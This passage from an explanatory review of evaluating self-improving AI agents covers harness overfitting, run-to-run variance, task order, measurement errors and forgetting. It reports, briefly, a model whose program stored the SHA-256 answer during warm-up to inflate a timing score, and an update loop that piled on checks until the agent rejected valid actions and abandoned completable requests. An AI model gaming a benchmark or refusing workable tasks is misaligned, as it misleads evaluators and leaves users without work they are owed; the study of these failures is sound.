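A new harness can score higher partly because it uses more computation. On CREATE, which rewards a model for producing many good and varied answers, one new harness called Claude Haiku 4.5 twenty times per question. Giving the starting harness a similar amount of computation recovered 49% of the gain. With a Qwen model, the starting harness outperformed the new one when given similar computation. Such a gain may carry over fully to new questions, but a customer could have gotten it by paying for more computation.

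Choosing updates by their scores on separate tasks helps with some of these problems. Ding and colleagues tried this with Meta Harness, giving the agent that wrote the edits only an overall score on a validation set. Choosing by validation score instead of search score raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in 6. The average improvement was about 8 points on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but less than one point on LiveMath, where the validation questions contained the same artefact. Some validation sets were also very small, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 for SWE-bench Verified, so chance must have affected which updates were chosen.

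Breaking down the gain can't replace a held-out test, because the breakdown can miss overfitting. Ding and colleagues treat the overfitting share as a minimum and the remainder as a maximum, since their search may miss a shortcut. In two SWE-bench Verified cases, they assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet the new harness did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Lucky selection could explain this, because it leaves no shortcut in the code to switch off, so its effect ends up in the remainder.

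### What separates the studies that found transfer

The clearest difference lies in the evidence that decided which updates survived.

| Search | How it chose what to keep | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Private scores from three kinds of work; 7 of 99 rewrites passed | Better on four outside benchmarks |
| Anthropic's agents with several benchmarks | Scores on three to five benchmarks | Better on the sealed benchmarks for all ten failures |
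| Anthropic's agents with one benchmark | Score on Open Prompt Injection | Worse on one outside benchmark, about the same on another |
| GEPA | Score on 12 tasks | 7 of 20 attempts passed, against 10 before |
| HyperAgents | Best of up to five versions on the tasks it learned from | No clear change |
| SIA-H | Kept its last version, whatever its score | No clear change |

Variety in the benchmarks probably matters because a trick that suits one benchmark is unlikely to help on several. The two Anthropic searches come closest to testing this directly, although the search that used one benchmark covered only prompt injection. AIDE² also had many more candidates to choose from than HyperAgents, which produced four. A system that keeps nearly everything it writes depends on good early ideas.

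The content of an update also gives a clue about whether its gains will carry over. AIDE² learned to keep its prompts short and Meta Harness learned to check whether a command had finished, while GEPA's prompt filled up with notes on particular tasks. An evaluator can read changes like these before running any new tasks, which isn't possible with changes to a model's weights. Testing is still necessary, because even the rule that hurt HyperAgents on the carbon dioxide task is sensible general advice about statistics.

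Whether gains carry over also depends on the starting system. AIDE² began with an agent that wasted most of its prompt, and fixing such an obvious inefficiency is likely to help on almost any task. The four systems in *RecurSciBench* were finished research designs, so there may have been less to fix.

The most favourable results also came from developers testing their own systems, while outside testers found small or doubtful gains. There are too few studies, and their models, budgets and tasks differ too much, to tell how much of that pattern comes from who ran the test. A more informative experiment would repeat the AIDE² search several times with one kind of task behind the gate instead of three, and run every resulting agent on the same outside benchmarks.

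## Repeated runs, task order and measurement errors

Many of the gains described so far come from a single run of the update loop. Running the same system again on the same tasks can give a different result, because a language model's output is partly random and each update builds on earlier ones. When outside researchers repeated the runs of two well-known memory methods, one method's gain shrank and the other's disappeared.

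### Two memory methods, run again

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce retested two methods that let a web-browsing agent learn through its memory. They had developed neither method. The simpler one, described in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), uses a language model to turn completed tasks into short step-by-step workflows. In the Salesforce tests, the workflows came only from successful tasks, and the agent saw all of them during every later task. The other method, ReasoningBank, also draws lessons from failures and retrieves only the lessons that seem relevant.

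The researchers used three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, map and code-hosting sites), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require the agent to interpret images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The tests were online and started with an empty memory. The agent used GPT-5-mini and completed three full runs in each setting. The researchers also tried two shuffled task orders on two of the benchmarks, with three runs each. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

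| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
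| SCUBA, default order | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

The score without memory is the same in every order because that agent starts each task afresh.

In the default task order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, but a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time if memory made no difference (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07, so a small real gain is quite possible.

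*ReasoningBank* had reported gains of 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points on WebArena with three older models. One reason for the difference is that newer agents have less to learn. On the original study's 684 tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 55.3 without memory, higher than the 53.9 Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached with ReasoningBank. But when Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro themselves, it gained only 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the original study. They used a different harness and more tasks, so this doesn't show that the original result was luck. They also gave the method an advantage by telling the lesson-writing model whether each attempt had actually succeeded, whereas the original study relied on another model's judgement.

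### How much the runs differed

The three benchmarks divide into 12 groups of tasks, such as the 180 WebArena tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting site. With two memory methods, that makes 24 comparisons of the spread of scores with and without memory. Memory increased the spread in 17 of the 24, and by more than 50% in 11. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

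Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If memory had no effect on the spread, about 7 of 24 comparisons would still show an increase of more than 50% by chance, so 11 is suggestive but not conclusive. Results with other models weaken the case further, since ReasoningBank increased the spread in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

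There is much stronger evidence that runs differ a lot, whether or not memory contributes to the differences. On WebArena's 106 forum tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's best and worst runs with ReasoningBank were 13.2 points apart. Three runs can also understate the variation. On the shopping tasks, the standard deviation of ReasoningBank's scores rose from 1.3 points over three runs to 2.5 over six.

Ye and colleagues found similar results with a third method, in which an agent keeps its memory in files and can edit its own prompts. On a benchmark of office software, the average score fell from 24.5 to 22.3 with one model and from 30.5 to 29.7 with another.

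### Why early luck compounds

When the route planner on WebArena's map site failed to load, the agent sometimes calculated the straight-line distance between two places and guessed the driving time from that. One task asked whether a person could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in the city within an hour. The agent answered yes by this method, received full credit and saved the method as a lesson. Chance largely determined whether and when the agent saved it in a given run, and the earlier it did, the more often it used the method on later tasks.

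Without memory, a lucky answer affects one task, and over hundreds of tasks good and bad luck mostly cancel out. With memory, one lucky answer can change how the agent handles every similar task for the rest of the run. As a rough model,

variance of a run's score = H + T/N

where N is the number of tasks, T is the average variance from chance on a single task, and H is the variance that arises because each run builds up a different memory.

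Suppose differences in memory between runs give the scores a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance on single tasks gives them 2 points. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points. Using four times as many tasks only reduces this to about 3.2, because the variation from memory stays the same. Averaging four complete runs reduces it to 1.8.

An evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole run, from the empty memory to the last task. Repeating each task several times within one run measures how much results vary with a single memory, but not how much the memory itself would differ between runs. For a system that edits its own harness, such as AIDE², the evaluator has to repeat the whole search.

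Repeating a run is sometimes cheap. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a full WebArena run without memory and expected memory to add little to the cost. Repeating long tasks with the largest models can cost far more.

### The order of the tasks

The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers and runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after about the 150th. They suspect that the benchmark writers began with simple tasks. An agent that meets the simple tasks first can fill its memory with lessons from successes before it reaches the hard ones.

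In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory on WebArena, and Agent Workflow Memory averaged more than 5 points below it. ReasoningBank in a shuffled order also scored below the agent without memory when run with two other models. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks than in the default order.

The easy-to-hard explanation is plausible but untested. Shuffling changes both when the hard tasks arrive and which tasks follow one another. A better test would shuffle the tasks but keep the easier ones first. If the loss disappeared, the order of difficulty would be the likely cause.

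The order of learning episodes can also change which method ranks first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* reports a test that changed only the order of five learning episodes and kept the held-out tasks, settings and random seeds the same. SkillOpt, a method that rewrites an agent's stored skills, came first in the original order, SkillBoost in the reversed order, and Consolidated Memory in a third order. Testing only one order would not have shown that the ranking depended on it.

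Some rankings are more robust to task order. The method in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) had the highest final average in three different orders of mathematics, science and coding, although its own developers ran the test. Other developers now vary task order in their experiments. *EASE* (2026) puts 120 household tasks in six orders and starts each order with an empty memory. *AgentStream* (2026) averages its results over three random seeds, each with a different order. The average therefore depends less on any one order, but with only one run per order, nobody can separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

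### Lessons from unclear tasks

To find out why memory hurt, Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons ReasoningBank had stored. Many were sensible advice for a different situation. The model that wrote the lessons had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it often recommended programming interfaces (APIs) that the agent couldn't reach. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, but the test had no user to reply. An agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

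Vague requests led to other bad lessons. One task on the shopping site read, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard, but it gave dental advice and failed. It then stored a lesson to ask about a patient's symptoms before offering medical guidance. Scoring errors could also lead to bad lessons. The agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the scorer accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

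The researchers tried to fix this without rewriting the tasks. They gave the lesson-writing model the scoring rules for each finished task, a record of failed clicks and entries, and an instruction to avoid strategies the browser couldn't support. The agent did not see the scoring rules while it worked.

According to Ye and colleagues, this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8 to 52.7 in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. That is about a third of the way back to its default-order score, or a little under half the way back to the score without memory. The agent without memory still did better in both orders. Unclear tasks therefore explain at most part of the loss. The remedy may also be hard to use outside a benchmark, because scoring rules often contain the right answer, which a live product would rarely have.

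### How an untrained model can appear to improve

Repeated measurement matters for changes to a model's weights too. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited several ways of training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. All of them used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one method, STaR, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the known answer. In another, it had no answer key and trained on solutions that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. The study also included distillation for comparison, in which the model trained on correct solutions from a stronger model.

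As a control, one study ran the same tests on a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B. Because this copy received no further training, any improvement in its scores had to be a measurement error. The study found seven kinds of error, each of which would have led to a false conclusion.

The simplest measurement error came from using one answer per problem. The frozen copy answered the same 200 problems twice, with its settings fixed so that it always chose the most likely next word. On the second attempt, it appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches. Rounding differs slightly depending on which requests share a batch, and these differences can change an answer. When the researchers sent requests one at a time in a separate test, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to 4.

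To fix this, they collected 128 answers per problem and estimated how often the model solves it. After the first test, a problem changed status only if its solve rate moved out of the range between 41% and 59%. By this measure, the frozen copy learned no problems and lost one.

A more serious error affects claims that a model has gained a new ability. Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly solvable if the model failed every attempt before training and solved it at least once afterwards. With 128 attempts each time, the frozen copy showed the same change without any training on 7 of 25 problems from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

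Rare successes explain this. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time. If it then makes another 128 attempts at the same success rate, it has about a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once. The rule therefore selects problems that the model failed by chance before training, and the model can solve them afterward without having improved.

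All seven of the frozen copy's gains were single successes, so requiring two successes reduced the false gains to zero in that comparison. But the researchers had tested the untrained model 11 times, because every training run began with such a test, and these tests could form 110 before-and-after pairs. Across the pairs, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems that the model had never solved in the earlier test. In one training run, majority voting had an apparent gain of 1 problem in 21, or 4.8%, which is no more than an untrained model gains. Measuring the background error once was therefore not enough. Even four tests of the untrained model could give a misleading rate, and the estimate became stable only with about nine.

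Xu and colleagues replaced the rule with a statistical test of each problem against all 1,408 answers from the untrained model. When they held back each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as the "after" result, this method produced no false gains.

The other four errors concern the design of a study:

| Source of error | False conclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation taught the model to write longer solutions, and the share cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% | The most effective method destroys the most abilities | Record how many answers reach the limit |
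| A pilot study used only 112 problems | Two methods do equally well | Calculate the number needed beforehand |
| Each method had one training run | Majority voting destroys fewer abilities than STaR | Train at least three times |
| A safety test had 10 prompts | Training makes the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests | Use a larger test (with 50 prompts, the finding disappeared) |

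Some gains remained after these checks. On AIME, distillation raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points in three training runs, while majority voting changed it by +3.3, -1.5 and +0.7 points. In each run, distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. No form of self-training improved results on more than 2. The comparison was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a larger set of problems that the model could only just solve or narrowly failed. However, after STaR the model failed 106 problems that it had solved before, compared with about 8 for a frozen copy.

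The audit covers one family of models and only three short rounds of training, so it doesn't rule out that longer self-training could add new abilities.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. Three runs used the same problems in the same order, yet the model broke down into endless repetition after one update in one run, two in another and three in the last. In the run that took two updates, the share of AIME answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. The share of answers that agreed with the majority also rose, from 78% to 86%, so a developer who watched only this internal metric would have missed the failure.

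### When the average and the count disagree

The summary can mislead even when each task is measured soundly. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on long research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. To find out whether experience helped, the researchers stopped each agent near the middle of its work and continued with two copies, one that kept its notes and history and one that had only the unfinished program. They then compared the next version each copy saved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

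With the model Kimi-K2.7-Code, experience helped on 17 of 32 tasks and hurt on 10, but the average score fell by 0.0127. A few programs written with experience were incomplete and scored zero, which outweighed many small gains. The total loss over the 32 tasks was about 0.41, and a single program falling from 0.5 to zero would account for all of it. The 17-to-10 split isn't decisive either, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 25% of the time if experience had no effect.

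The more useful summary depends on how much harm a failure does. The zeros matter to a shop whose agent sometimes stops working altogether. In this experiment, the incomplete programs were intermediate versions that the agent might have finished later, so the average probably exaggerates the harm.

Reporting only the best of several runs can also hide differences in reliability. In the main comparison, each model attempted 36 tasks three times. The strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 on the average of the three runs but by only 0.122 on the best of them. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

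A model's best score can also rise because of a trick that doesn't improve the result being measured. Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied such a lesson to a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a digital fingerprint of data. Its program stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. The best score of three runs rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster. Gemini's average score across all the tasks in that experiment fell slightly when it used lessons.

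### What to ask about a single run

A single run can be enough when the gain is much larger than the usual variation. Any one of the three distillation runs would have shown that the method improved AIME scores. The first run of majority voting, with its gain of 3.3 points, would have pointed in the wrong direction about the second. For a claim that rests on one run, a reader can ask:

- **How far apart are repeated runs of similar systems?** If the developer gives no figure, other studies offer a rough guide. On the GitLab tasks, two runs of the same agent without memory could differ by 4.4 points, so a 4-point gain from one run on a test of that size is weak evidence.
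- **What did the frozen version score when it took the same test again?** Its apparent gains and losses show how much change the test reports when nothing has changed.
- **Who chose the order of the tasks?** A gain in an easy-to-hard order may not survive in a product whose users send requests in any order.
- **Is the headline number an average, a best result or a count?** The developer should also report the worst run and the number of zeros.
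- **How good was the starting system?** A method that helped an older model may add little to a newer one.

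## Tests for the loss of earlier abilities

An update can reliably raise a system's score and still make the system lose an earlier ability. In the audit of Qwen3-8B, for example, training on the model's own solutions improved its accuracy on one set of problems, but the model then failed many others that it had solved before. The retention pool is meant to catch such losses by testing earlier abilities after the system has trained on new ones.

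### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Unless the developer adds something to protect older tasks, training on new material adjusts those weights only to reduce the error on that material, so the network can lose earlier abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this loss in 1989, in networks that learned one thing after another, and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

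A network can forget earlier tasks even when it has enough capacity to learn them all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The network read 83% of the test digits correctly when it learned all the versions shuffled together, but only 53% when it learned them one after another. With five passes through the data instead of one, the shuffled score rose to 89% and the sequential score fell to 43%. Their method stores some examples of each old task and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them. It reached 86% when learning the versions in sequence with one pass.

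Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive how much damage a small update does. If the weights start at the best nearby setting for the old tasks, then

increase in old-task error ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the slope of the error on the new task, η sets the step size, and H is the curvature of the old-task error, meaning how sharply that error rises as the weights move in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of length 0.1 then raises the old-task error by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. Two updates of the same size can therefore differ a hundredfold in the harm they do, so a developer can't assume that a small change is safe. The formula holds only for small, smooth changes. Yu and colleagues extend the idea to edited instructions and stored notes, but there it is more of an analogy because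 a sentence has no slope.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls this kind of overwriting "collision". Developers can instead give new material its own weights, which protects old abilities but makes transfer between old and new learning harder. They can also mix old examples into the new training, if they still have those examples and are allowed to use them.

### The accuracy matrix

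Suppose the shop trains a small model of its own, first on refunds, then on late parcels, then on warranty claims. It saves a snapshot after each stage and tests every snapshot on held-out requests of all three kinds. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed recording such results in a matrix, with a row for each snapshot and a column for each task. The table also includes the model's scores before any training, as a baseline.

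| Snapshot | Refunds | Late parcels | Warranty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After refunds | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| After late parcels | 60 | 85 | 15 |
| After warranty claims | 50 | 70 | 90 |

If the shop tests only what the model has just learned, it sees scores of 80%, 85% and 90% but misses the fall in the model's score on refunds from 80% to 50%.

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after stage i, b(j) the score on task j before training, and T the number of tasks. *Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

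Σ R(T, j) / T = (50 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 70

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For every task except the last, it takes the final score minus the score just after the model learned that task:

Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)] / (T − 1) = [(50 − 80) + (70 − 85)] / 2 = −22.5

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on tasks still to come. For every task except the first, it takes the score just before the model trains on that task, minus the baseline:

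Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)] / (T − 1) = [(20 − 10) + (15 − 10)] / 2 = +7.5

The model therefore lost an average of 22.5 points on its first two tasks, but each stage gave it a small head start on the next.

*Forgetting* has more than one definition. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) defines it as the best earlier score on each task minus the current score. In the example this gives 22.5, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed, because each old task peaked right after its own training. If the refunds score had risen from 80 to 88 during the second stage and then dropped to 50, the loss on that task would be 38 points under this definition and 30 under backward transfer.

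Measuring forgetting against the best earlier score can overstate it because of the winner's curse. If a frozen model has a 70% chance of handling each of 100 requests every time it takes the test, the best of ten earlier scores will average about 77%. The next test will then seem to show about 7 points of forgetting, on average, even though the model hasn't changed.

Backward transfer can also mislead because a model that never learned a task has nothing to forget. When the digit-reading network learned 20 versions of its task in sequence, backward transfer was −8 points with one pass through the data and −40 with five. But the network trained with one pass averaged only about 61% on each version just after learning it, compared with 81% for the network trained with five. An evaluator should report these just-after-learning scores alongside backward transfer.

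Average accuracy gives every task equal weight, but customers may ask about some subjects more often than others. In the shop's matrix, average accuracy rises from 36.7% to 53.3% to 70%. But if 80% of customers ask about refunds and 10% about each of the other subjects, the share of requests that the model handles correctly falls from 67% to 58% to 56%.

### What the matrix misses

The matrix covers only the abilities that someone chose to test, so it could miss that the shop's model has also become worse at writing in French or spotting fraud. Even within a column, the score can stay the same if the model newly fails ten cases but newly passes ten others. Only a case-by-case count of regressions would show those losses.

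Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, added a partial safeguard. They trained three models, each with about a billion weights, on central-bank statements, then school science, then arithmetic, with 500 examples of each. After every stage they also ran the model on a fixed reference set that no stage had used for training. They compared its probabilities for the next word with those of the original model, using a measure called KL divergence:

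D = Σ p(new) × ln[p(new) / p(original)]

The sum covers every word that could come next, and D is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. Suppose the original model gave the right word a probability of 90% and one wrong word 10%, and the updated model gives them 55% and 45%. The right word is still the most likely, so accuracy stays the same, but D is about 0.41.

Arithmetic training moved the models furthest from their starting points, and Gemma moved more than Qwen or Llama. Paula and colleagues report cases in which task scores alone did not reveal harmful changes. But a high D shows only that a model has changed, as training is meant to make it do, so D is most useful for deciding where to test next.

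The matrix also misses temporary losses between snapshots. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training update, whereas earlier researchers had usually tested at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered. They named this drop the stability gap.

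In one experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of object in 20 successive groups while rehearsing stored examples from earlier groups. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier group since learning it averaged only 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 updates made this average appear to be 3.6%. Other ways of protecting old knowledge showed the same temporary drops in accuracy, which were larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

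How much the stability gap matters in practice depends on whether anyone uses the system during the drop. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, so a collapse halfway through training would not harm customers if the model had recovered by the end. When an agent revises its memory after every conversation, people use each intermediate version, so even a temporary drop would affect them.

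Live systems often have no clear boundary between one task and the next, so De Lange and colleagues also define windowed forgetting, the largest fall in a score within any window of consecutive tests. If a system scores 80, 78, 60, 75 and 79 on five consecutive tests, its windowed forgetting over three tests is 20 points, although the last score is only one point below the first.

A low score can also exaggerate a loss. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual test demands perfect recall without a reminder, and proposes testing image classifiers again after showing them a few examples. Suppose two of the shop's models have each fallen from 80% to 50% on refunds. After five worked examples, one scores 78% and the other 55%. The first model probably kept most of what it had learned. Some of the recovery could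 be new learning, so the evaluator should give the same five examples to a model that never trained on refunds. Customers will still get a model that scores 50% unless the shop supplies the examples.

### A model that trains on its own notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own training material. The method is called SEAL and is unrelated to the audit gate of the same name. The model reads a short passage, lists its implications and fine-tunes itself on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards lists that lead to better answers. Without the passages in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about them before any update and 47.0% after it updated itself on the relevant passage.

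To test for forgetting, the researchers gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually with more updates but did not collapse completely. This result is a baseline, because the reward depended only on the newest passage and the method included nothing to preserve accuracy on earlier ones.

The model could learn from many passages at once, answering 43.8% of the questions correctly after training on material from 200 passages in a single run. As with the rotated digits, learning in sequence seems to be much of the problem, although the single run also differed in using five lists per passage. The forgetting test covered only passages the model had studied, so it didn't measure whether the model also got worse at mathematics or coding.

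### Forgetting in four parts of an agent

Yu and colleagues looked for forgetting in an agent's workflow (the part of the harness that sets the order of its steps), skill library, weights and stored memory. In each case the agent adapted to one kind of task and then to another. They compared ordinary updates with a protected version that discouraged changes to whatever had worked before. When updating weights, for example, the protected version penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier subjects.

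| Part that changed | Earlier tasks, then later ones | Earlier tasks, ordinary updates | Earlier tasks, protected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service requests, then complex ones | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skill library (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra, then geometry and number theory | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy, then biochemistry and dentistry | 29.4% | 30.5% |
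| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics, then geometry | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Both columns of scores come from after the later tasks, so the gap between them shows how much better one way of updating did than the other, not how much was forgotten. Yu and colleagues give an average from before the later tasks only for memory. It was 83.9%, and it fell by 2.3 points with ordinary updates and 0.6 with protected ones. With 200 questions in each of six comparisons, 2.3 points is about 28 answers out of 1,200. Yu and colleagues used one random seed, and the web-browsing agents that Ye and colleagues retested often varied by more than 2.3 points from run to run.

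The workflow result looks largest, but it comes from only 68 simple requests, of which the protected workflow handled 35 and the ordinary one 27. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six. The protected workflow also did better on the complex requests, 33.4% to 23.9%, even though the ordinary updates had targeted those. The ordinary workflow may therefore have been worse in general, regardless of what it had forgotten.

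In the researchers' description of the two workflows, the ordinary update loop kept adding steps to check the agent's work after failures on complex requests. Each check made sense for a long, difficult request, but together the checks made the agent reject valid actions that were slightly unusual and abandon requests it could have completed.

The skill library held at most 30 entries and discarded the least-used ones when full. Yu and colleagues report that algebra scores fell as skills for later subjects displaced older ones. But in the final scores, protection helped most on number theory, the last subject, where it added 2.4 points for one model and 2.6 for the other. No later subject could have displaced those skills, so some of the benefit must have another source, such as better-organised entries. In the weights experiment, the small Qwen model scored 29.4% on anatomy, barely above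 the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its score had little room to fall.

The study makes forgetting plausible in all four parts of an agent, but it establishes the size of the loss only for memory, where the loss was small.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Memory can also decay when the tasks stay the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn past attempts into general lessons and keep revising those lessons. For one test, they chose 19 abstract visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of them. (The paper's abstract says that it failed on 54%, which seems to confuse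 failures with successes.) When the model instead wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, it still solved every puzzle.

Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved probably exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes may have been lucky. In a larger repeat, with ten complete runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. The fall between the first round and the tenth is about three times the standard deviation between runs. Lucky selection can't explain this fall, because the researchers had chosen the puzzles before either round.

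Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once without memory, but only 22 after the first round. This is weaker evidence because they picked the 33 puzzles on the basis that the model could solve them without memory, which guaranteed the perfect starting score.

They distinguish this decay from catastrophic forgetting because no new task displaced the old ones. Instead, the lessons became distorted as agents merged lessons from unrelated types of puzzle or dropped the conditions under which a rule applied. In a simulated household, lessons from one chore misled an agent on a similar chore that had an extra cleaning step.

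The researchers then let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, with four different models:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then got worse. Measuring the decline from a model's best score overstates it, because that score is the highest point on a noisy curve. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. Two models ended 10 points below their score without memory, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points ahead. The paper's statement that every model fell to its no-memory level or below is therefore wrong for Claude Sonnet 5.

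To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

| Permitted changes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add lessons and rewrite old ones | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

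The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step, but the figures don't clearly support that. Banning rewriting added 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. Errors in old lessons apparently affected new ones even when the old text was not rewritten. The raw records did best, which is consistent with the strong results for plain history in Continual Learning Bench.

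### Undoing the damage

Any part of a system can be restored if someone saved a snapshot, but restoring weights loses more of the later gains than restoring memory or the harness. If the shop restores the model snapshot from before the warranty stage, the refunds score rises from 50% to 60%, but the warranty score drops from 90% to 15%. The shop can't undo only the training that hurt refunds, because its effects aren't separate from the rest.

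LoRA's add-on weights make this a little easier. Paula and colleagues could switch theirs off to get the original model back. But they trained a single add-on on all three tasks, so they could not remove the arithmetic training while keeping the science training. A separate add-on for each task would allow that, but less learning would transfer between tasks.

Repairing an agent's memory can be as simple as deleting one entry. Zhang and colleagues deleted a single workflow from a shopping agent's memory, and the agent's success rate rose. The workflow had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Harness edits are often just as easy to reverse. In SEAGym, fixing one message-order error restored performance on dozens of tasks.

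These repairs depend on what the system kept. If an agent rewrites a lesson and discards the attempts behind it, nobody can tell what the lesson left out, so the shop should store the original conversations even if the agent normally reads only the lessons.

An evaluator can also find which part of an agent caused a loss by swapping in parts from an earlier snapshot. If Friday's agent does worse on refunds than Monday's, the evaluator can run Friday's agent with Monday's memory. If the score recovers, the new memory caused the loss. If it doesn't, the evaluator can try Monday's harness, then Monday's weights. The method fails when parts depend on each other, for example if the new instructions refer to notes that exist only in the new memory.

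Being easy to repair doesn't make a loss harmless, because somebody has to notice it first.

### When forgetting is the right answer

Some forgetting is an improvement. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, its agent should stop telling customers they have 30. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that because human preferences change, a model shouldn't treat everything it once learned as equally worth keeping. In the memory experiment above, the agent's accuracy was 14 points higher when it could delete lessons than when it could only add them.

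An accuracy matrix with a fixed answer key counts such changes as losses. Suppose the shop has 100 old test questions, and the new policy changes the right answer to 20 of them. The table compares two updated agents with the agent before the update.

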